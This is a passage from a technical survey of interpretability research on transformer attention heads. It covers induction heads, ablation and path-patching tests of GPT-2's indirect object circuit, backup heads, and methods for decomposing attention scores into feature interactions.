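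The final hypothesis restores 89 percent and keeps the circuit's central idea, a match between recent tokens and the tokens just before the attended one, so the 35 percent does not disprove the circuit. When Chan and colleagues described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original account, those researchers predicted the results roughly correctly, so they already regarded the account as a simplification. But the test covers one small model without MLP layers and a selected set of tokens, and the percentages were lower when measured on all tokens.

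### Ablation with the patterns held fixed

Olsson and colleagues were interested in these heads mainly because of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. In their models, this difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads.

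The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism, including the mistakes it would cause. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" after this period. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

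k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Training sets the number α for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a single head can match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that one-layer models had failed to develop it because they lacked access to the preceding token.

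They also ablated heads one at a time in the small models, using a "pattern-preserving" method that sets one head's output to zero while holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed from a normal run.

The ablated head can then affect the prediction only through what it writes to the logits and through the values of later heads. In an attention-only model, the ablation subtracts every term that contains the head, apart from normalisation, so the result is easy to interpret.

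In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. The researchers attribute this to a damaged model predicting fewer tokens from general knowledge, which leaves more predictions that context can improve.

Freezing the patterns also hides the previous-token head's main contribution. In the "Dursley" example, setting that head's output to zero would normally remove the match, so the attention weight on "ley" would drop from 0.98 to 0.017 and the induction head would add 0.08 to the logit instead of 4.9. With a frozen pattern, the attention weight stays at 0.98 and the induction head still adds 4.9, so the previous-token head looks useless even though the circuit depends on it. The method therefore can't show how any head affects where later heads attend. The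 evidence for that part of the circuit comes from the model's weights, the smeared keys and causal scrubbing.

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
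| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The paper also offers a rival explanation for the abrupt change, which is that a model may first learn to combine heads across layers at that moment, so that induction heads and many other composed mechanisms form together. In a large model, the other mechanisms could then account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The "medium" rating for the last claim seems generous, because the correlation is based on only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model.

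### Ablation and attention knockout in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablations on two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. This few-shot learning is a narrower kind of in-context learning than the drop in loss over the course of a text.

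They selected heads by prefix-matching score alone, using 50 random tokens repeated four times. In Llama 3 8B, about 3 percent of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scored 0.98. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent of heads with averages over other texts. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Another was to tell fruit-and-animal pairs from furniture-and-profession pairs. If the question was about "mango shark", no other pair in the prompt began with "mango", so copying the label from an exact match wouldn't work.

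In a second test, attention knockout, the heads still run, but Crosbie and Shutova masked certain positions in the same way as the causal mask hides later tokens. For each token they blocked the positions directly after earlier tokens of the same category, which is where an induction head would attend. These are the accuracies with ten examples, in percent:

| Model and task | Unchanged | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Top 3%, attention blocked | Random 3% ablated |
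|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. In Llama, ablating about ten of the 1,024 heads removed most of what the model had learned from the examples about the letter sequences, while ablating random heads had a much smaller effect. This is strong causal evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores are important for these tasks.

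The knockout results are harder to interpret. Blocking the pattern did less damage than removing the heads in these rows for Llama, but more for InternLM2, from which Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads depend on this pattern. Another explanation is that the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, so the heads pass on information from the wrong positions. This could do more harm than replacing their output with an average. Blocking an equal number of other positions in the same heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

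The knockout also removes more than the induction head's choice among matches. The answer comes after a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons are the labels, so blocking these positions prevents the heads from reading any label when the model answers, whether or not it belongs to a similar example. The test therefore shows that the heads need access to the labels, but not that they select the right one by matching.

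Crosbie and Shutova compared accuracy on ordinary language tasks with ten examples and with none. In Llama, ablating the top 1 percent of heads reduced the gain from the examples by 63.8 percent on a task about subjective and objective sentences, while ablating random heads reduced it by 11.8 percent. On film-review sentiment, ablating the top heads eliminated the gain. On a hate-speech task, there was no clear difference between ablating induction heads and ablating random ones. They acknowledge that a high prefix-matching score is only a proxy for the full mechanism and that other mechanisms may contribute.

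### How much in-context learning is induction?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head writes a vector that represents the task shown by the examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding such vectors to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples.

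Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Some heads score highly on both measures, so an experiment that ablates the top induction heads can remove function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the overlapping ones, accuracy fell much less. This weakens the interpretation of Crosbie and Shutova's ablations, though not the results. The heads they ablated matter, but perhaps partly because of a different computation those heads also perform. That computation can't be identified from a prefix-matching score or the stripe it measures, because both describe only where a head attends.

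The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because they measured the fall in loss over a text rather than few-shot learning. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, and an induction head lowers the loss on all of them. But a few-shot task may require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, which copying can't supply. Induction therefore still plausibly accounts for much of the fall in loss, but it no longer seems likely to explain most few-shot learning in large models.

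Yin and Steinhardt also observed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they suggest that induction may make the later mechanism easier to learn. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025, revised in 2026) tested whether models need this stage by excluding from the training loss every token that an induction head could predict correctly. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and copied much less, but they did about as well as normally trained models on tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Models can evidently learn these abilities without much induction, though it may be a common route to them.

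## Testing attention patterns in the indirect object circuit

In GPT-2 small, induction heads are also part of a larger circuit, where they do more than help predict a repeated token. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model has to avoid repeating the subject, "John".

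Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names and measured the model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the subject's name. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the subject's name.

### The heads in order of computation

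The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head's label gives the layer and then the head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Main attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
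| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to the second "John" | Steer later heads away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
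| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Final "to" to various names | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

Some of these patterns are much weaker than the table suggests. Head 5.8, for example, gives "went" more attention than any other token except the first, but the weight is below 0.1.

### From attention to the logit

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits with path patching. For example, to measure the direct effect of head 9.9, they ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no repeated name to rule out. They then reran the original sentence with head 9.9's output from the other version and every other head's output kept at its original value. The change could reach the logits through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other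 heads.

This lowered the logit difference sharply for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and raised it for 10.7 and 11.10. Only then did the researchers examine the attention patterns. From the final "to", the first three heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they find the right name and copy it. (Head 9.6 is the one that Ahmad and colleagues split into singular directions.)

To test this, the researchers compared each head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed towards that name's logit. Over 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81. This connects the pattern to the output, but only for the names in these sentences. To test copying more generally, they took the residual vector at a name after the first MLP layer, applied the head's W_OV as if the head attended only there, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than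 95 percent of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The negative name movers attend to names in the same way as the name movers, but they write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, these heads scored 98 percent on the copying test, compared with 12 percent for an average head. Later work explains their behavior as copy suppression. Someone with only the attention patterns would have put all five heads in one class.

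### Why the name movers choose "Mary"

Copying doesn't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to the first "John". The keys at those two positions can't encode that "John" will be repeated, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the second "John". That information has to reach the name movers through their queries at the final "to".

Wang and colleagues therefore patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. They changed one earlier head, saved the resulting queries, inserted them into a normal run, and recomputed everything after them. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". This is direct evidence that these heads cause the attention pattern through Q-composition.

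These four S-inhibition heads give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51. They could be passing on the name itself (avoid "John") or its earlier location (avoid that position). To separate these two signals, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Random names in the same places preserve the position signal but not the name. Swapping the first two names preserves the name but reverses the position signal. These were the logit differences:

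| Name in the signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| The subject ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The indirect object ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a sum of two separate effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the subject's name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the indirect object's name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. When both signals are reversed, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, so the model favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the two signals to test whether a method can locate known variables inside the S-inhibition heads.

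The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but carry information about where the first one is. The duplicate-token and induction heads write this information at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads read it from there through V-composition. Patching those earlier heads with an altered position signal caused at least 88 percent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8 percent of that drop.

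This result would be hard to guess from an induction head's pattern. The head attends from the second "John" to "went", which suggests that it predicts "went" as the next token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do copy in this way on repeated random tokens. In this circuit, however, their output matters because it carries the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues also looked for the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, but found no head that significantly affected the induction heads' queries. The previous-token heads affected the induction heads' keys, as in the simpler induction circuit.

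### What the position signal contains

Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the position signal was. They had ruled out absolute position, because patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer beginning left the logit difference practically unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56). They expected most of the signal to be the distance between the two mentions of "John".

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* by training sparse autoencoders on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. In layer 5, which contains induction heads, they set one feature at a time to zero and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three respond to repeated tokens, depending on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". The model seems to distinguish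 the "John" of "Mary and John" from the "John" of "John and Mary".

Kissane and colleagues then tested this without the autoencoders. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had other names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between the two mentions, but still had the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 percent of its logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. When the replacement sentences differed from the originals only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43 percent.

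The first result is strong evidence that the signal isn't distance, since the extra text changed the distance. The second shows that "and" itself matters, and that the signal isn't simply "first name" or "second name". The reason 43 percent remains is less clear. The model may treat "alongside" partly like "and", or these layers may carry some other useful information.

The attention patterns gave little reason to suspect any of this. An induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and" in "When John and Mary went" and "went" in "When Mary and John went". Both patterns are what induction predicts. The earlier patching experiments couldn't reveal it either, because every template joined the two names with "and". Swapping the names therefore changed both their distance from the second "John" and which side of "and" they were on.

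### Backup heads and what ablation can miss

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, other heads had become the main contributors. They kept the eight strongest that had no other role and called them backup name movers. Four of these attend and write much like the name movers, but the rest vary. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to "John".

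The name movers therefore matter in the intact model even though removing them changes little. The backup heads may seem unimportant until the name movers are gone. Ablating heads one at a time can underestimate the importance of both groups.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the compensation more directly. On their sentences, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but fixed the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response accounted for part of the model's resilience.

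Their method for finding such heads compares the effect of ablating a head u before and after removing a chosen set S:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

With the three name movers as S, this score separated the eight backup heads from the other candidates with an AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the score doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disturbance. However, using the score requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

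Backup heads account for only part of the apparent repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the negative name movers became less negative, and head 10.7 started to help. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured how these groups interact. Ablating the two negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270. Ablating the name movers as well left it only 0.136 above its original value, a drop of about 2.13. With the negative heads in place, ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by about 0.2 for Wang and colleagues and 0.3 for Gong and colleagues. The studies used different sentences, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the repair is reduced opposition. The negative heads have less to suppress when less of the model's output favours "Mary".

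Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components in general don't switch on after damage. Instead of only deleting a signal, they vary its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (reversed), and model another component's contribution as

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the signal always reduces the contribution, so weakening the signal increases it. Suppose own is 1.5 and γ is −1. The component contributes 0.5 in the intact model, 1.0 at half strength and 1.5 when the signal is gone. A component that switched on only after serious damage would stay at 0.5 until then and then jump.

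In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed such a line, all with a negative γ. This fits Gong and colleagues' observation that the backup heads respond more as more name movers are removed. The name "backup" is slightly misleading, since these heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues also tested the 26 heads together. Write F(C) for the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, apart from the MLP layers, and F(M) for that of the full model. They used three criteria:

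- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 percent of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same set of heads K, so |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.
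- **Minimality** requires every head to make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is gone. Each changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value.

The circuit clearly fails the hardest completeness test. The worst sets of heads mixed several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The minimality test is also weaker than it sounds, because it measures only the size of the change, not its direction. Head 9.6 passes because, after 9.9 and 10.0 were removed, removing it too raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

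A worse explanation can score better on faithfulness. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, differed from the full model by only 0.1, less than the full circuit did, but it was much less complete. Leaving out both heads that help and heads that hinder can still give the right total, because the two omissions cancel out.

An average can also hide large errors on individual inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found sentences from the original task, some with romantic contexts, on which the circuit's output was very different from the model's.

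The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness in the model. If the model rules out repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect.

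But the circuit doesn't fully explain this failure. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested similar sentences and found that the isolated circuit did much better than the full model. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to "John" because the ablation has removed the paths from other positions. The circuit gets the right answer because it leaves out information that leads the full model astray. Researchers could see this fault by comparing the attention patterns, but not from the circuit's accuracy alone.

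### A procedure for testing a pattern

Researchers can test other heads in the same order they used for the name movers. A large attention weight suggests a hypothesis about which position supplies information and what the head does with it. Researchers can first check the head's OV output, including its sign. If the output matches the hypothesis, they can then use path patching to change the head's queries or keys and see whether both its attention and the model's answer change as expected.

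Path patching usually gives an average over many sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces which earlier signals cause a head to attend from one token to another in a single sentence. This helps when the model uses different paths for different sentences.

If ablating a head has little effect, the ablation is worth repeating with likely backup or opposing heads also removed or frozen. The sentences used for patching matter just as much, because they have to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Testing the position signal meant changing the distance between the two mentions of "John" without moving the first one to the other side of "and".

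## Breaking an attention score into feature pairs

To study why heads in the indirect object circuit attended to particular names, researchers needed a different set of altered sentences for each question. Attribution graphs need less preparation. For a single prompt, they map how features in a model raise or lower one another's activations, from the input tokens to the predicted token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed such graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. Their graphs show what information the heads moved between positions, but not why the heads attended to those positions.

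### What frozen patterns leave out

Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the layers' outputs from a small number of active features. They also freeze every attention pattern, and the division in each normalisation step, at its value on the prompt. One feature then acts linearly on the input of a later one, and the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

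edge = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the source feature's activation, and w_st is the sum over all paths between the two features through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The edges into a feature sum to its total input. W_QK does not appear in this sum because the attention patterns are fixed.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a path to the output through features that promote the word's first letter, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show. Freezing the attention patterns made the previous-token head look useless in the ablations of induction circuits for the same reason.

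For some prompts, the main question is why the model attended to a particular word. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". This shows that the model says "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't explain why it chose that word out of the whole text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain that choice by breaking the attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

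### Multiplying out the score

Their method, QK attribution, uses the fact that an attention score is linear in each of the two residual vectors separately. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream writes the vector at position i as

x_i = f_1(i) d_1 + f_2(i) d_2 + … + c + ε_i

where f_a(i) is the activation of feature a at that position, d_a is the feature's direction, c is a constant vector and ε_i is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Putting this expression into the score for both positions gives

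√d × s_ij = the sum, over all pairs of features a and b, of f_a(i) f_b(j) d_aᵀ W_QK d_b, plus the terms that contain c or ε

Each term in the sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. Training fixes the number d_aᵀ W_QK d_b, and the text determines the two activations. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, counting the constant and the error on both sides. They add up exactly to the score if we treat the normalisation divisor as fixed. Researchers sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

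The query and key constants behave like the query and key biases in GPT-2. Apart from normalisation, only the query constant can affect where the head attends, by favouring some key features whatever the current token is.

Haiku also completes a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue" at the start and "Aunt Mary" at the end, with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found several separate interactions behind the attention to "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other on the two sides, and the query's constant favoured names in general. With invented numbers, already divided by √d, the terms might look like this:

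| Query side | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle | Key: any name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Constant | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The score is the total, 6.5. Each column sums to that key feature's marginal contribution, which is 3.2 for "token after Mary". Removing this feature from the key would lower the score to 3.3 and divide the weight on "Sue", relative to any other position, by exp(3.2), or about 25.

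The head makes at least two independent comparisons. If it made only one, every row of the table would be a multiple of the same row, and "Mary" would also interact with the aunt-or-uncle feature. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms of this kind. They call even the two-comparison description a dramatic oversimplification.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and most of their scores have nothing to do with the prediction. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. They call this number a head loading:

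loading = a_s a_t × (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × A_ij

The source feature s is at position j with direction v_s, and the target feature t is at position i with direction v_t. The loading multiplies the attention weight by what the OV circuit does with s, so a head that attends strongly to j but moves something else has a loading near zero.

The formula works only if the edge passes through one head at a time. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer and five layers to cross, that makes 13⁵ = 371,293 paths, not counting the different token positions each path could pass through.

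Kamath and colleagues break up these long paths by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads in one layer may still share an edge, but no edge runs through a chain of heads. They also tried keeping transcoders for the MLP layers and adding features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. With the residual-stream autoencoders, however, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge that includes them may hold only for the exact prompt being analyzed.

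### Aunt Sally

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to features at the last token that promote saying "Sally". These heads' attention scores combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only the key inputs of the heads with high loadings. With the values unchanged, the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good causal evidence that the feature affects where the heads attend. Ordinary steering of the residual stream could not have separated this effect from the feature's effect on what the heads copy.

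The intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is due to self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. The test therefore supports an account of a group of heads but provides little evidence about any single head.

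Kamath and colleagues also looked at the earlier step of the induction circuit, which records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". In small models, a head does this by attending one position back. The heads that did it in Haiku got most of their attention score from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." A pattern that looks purely positional could come partly from content. But they ignored position in this analysis, so they can't say how much position and content each contribute.

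### Choosing an answer by letter

Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph shows an edge from "B" to the output, but again does not show why the model attended to that option.

The heads with high loadings responded to "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. These features interacted with the query's constant, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interacted with query features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer, which strengthens the tendency here. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the key side at option B and, in further runs, added them to option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

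This leaves open how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. The graph doesn't let us trace the computation further, because much of the input from other tokens arrives through error nodes, which represent everything the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

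### Checking that a banana is yellow

Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to determine the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Working backwards from the answer, they reached a feature for plausible properties when the question said "yellow", and one for statements that clash when it said "red". Both received strong input from the word "banana", through features so similar that they couldn't explain the different results. The difference lay in which heads carried the edges. The researchers named one group concordance heads and the other discordance heads. The query was at the colour word and the key at "banana", and the interactions had these signs:

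| | Yellow and banana | Red and banana |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

Each group of heads therefore attends to "banana" when its own condition holds. Depending on the group, the OV circuit then turns roughly the same features of "banana" into a sign of plausibility or of discord. The answer in this circuit depends on which heads attend to "banana", and a graph that adds up all the heads in an edge can't show that.

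The eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed without an autoencoder, fit this account. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has a positive score with itself, so it raises the attention score when the query and key are similar. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

Kamath and colleagues also intervened on the yellow prompt by adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of one head could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that a statement may have to pass several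 checks to be accepted as correct, while one failed check is enough to reject it.

The same heads seem to check sums. When Haiku judges "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". If the 5 is replaced with a 6, the discordance heads attend to the "6". The relevant query feature responds to numbers separated by an interval of 5, so the model seems to recognise a property the sum should have without computing the answer. Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and attributions but no interventions on sums, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example. A computation of the sum could also be hidden in the error nodes.

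### What the score leaves out

A QK attribution explains one score, but an attention weight depends on all the scores in the row. In the invented example, "Sue" had a score of 6.5. In a short text where every other token scores near zero, "Sue" gets almost all the attention. If one other token scores 8.5, the weight on "Sue" is at most 0.12, even though the list of feature pairs for "Sue" is the same in both cases.

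Comparing two positions avoids part of this problem, since the softmax gives

log(A_ij / A_ik) = s_ij − s_ik

Subtracting one list of contributions from the other explains why a head attended more to position j than to position k. The method gives the terms for every position, including negative terms, but a researcher has to choose the right positions to compare. A long text has thousands of possible comparisons, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter.

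Position is missing as well. Rotary encoding puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K, so the strength of a feature pair becomes d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(i−j) W_K d_b and changes with distance. The expansion still works with the right rotation, but the features themselves don't contain the positional information. This could matter even for induction. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should presumably repeat the most recent one, and the features described so far don't explain how it would pick her out.

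### Starting from a chosen feature

Sparse autoencoders are responsible for the error terms and also for the choice of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without them. The researcher chooses a property and collects many queries q, each with a key k⁺ that matches the query in this property and a key k⁻ that doesn't, keeping everything else equal as far as possible. The contrastive covariance is

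ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

Interactions unrelated to the property cancel in the subtraction. The singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and in the keys. The number of singular values needed to reach 99 percent of ΔC's squared Frobenius norm is an estimate of how many dimensions the property takes up.

Lee and colleagues first tried this on single attention heads trained on artificial data with two known variables. The method found the right number of dimensions whenever the head was wide enough to keep the variables apart. In narrower heads, the variables shared dimensions and the estimates were inaccurate. Swapping both variables between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other.

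Some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Swapping the keys' components in these five dimensions moved much of the attention from an item of one category to an item of another, far more than swapping them in five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use something else.

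Another task had nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in. A head can find the box by the object's name or by its place in the order. Order took up two or three dimensions, and the name took up nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Projecting the query onto these dimensions splits each score into a part due to order, a part due to the name, and a remainder. The remainder shows how much of each token's score the explanation misses. But when the two sets of dimensions overlap, the split depends on which set the researcher removes first.

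The dimension counts can depend on the coordinates used for queries and keys, which are partly arbitrary. A change of coordinates M turns ΔC into M ΔC M⁻¹. This preserves the exact rank but not the singular values, so the 99 percent rule could give different counts for two heads that do the same thing. The trace doesn't change. It equals the average difference between q · k⁺ and q · k⁻, which is how much the property raises the score before division by √d.

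The main drawback, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers must already know which features to look for. The method could measure how much a head relies on "name of an aunt or uncle", but it wouldn't have found that feature.

### From pairs to rules

A list of feature pairs for one prompt may not apply to the next. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that hold across texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to use the features going into each head to predict when each of its output features is active.

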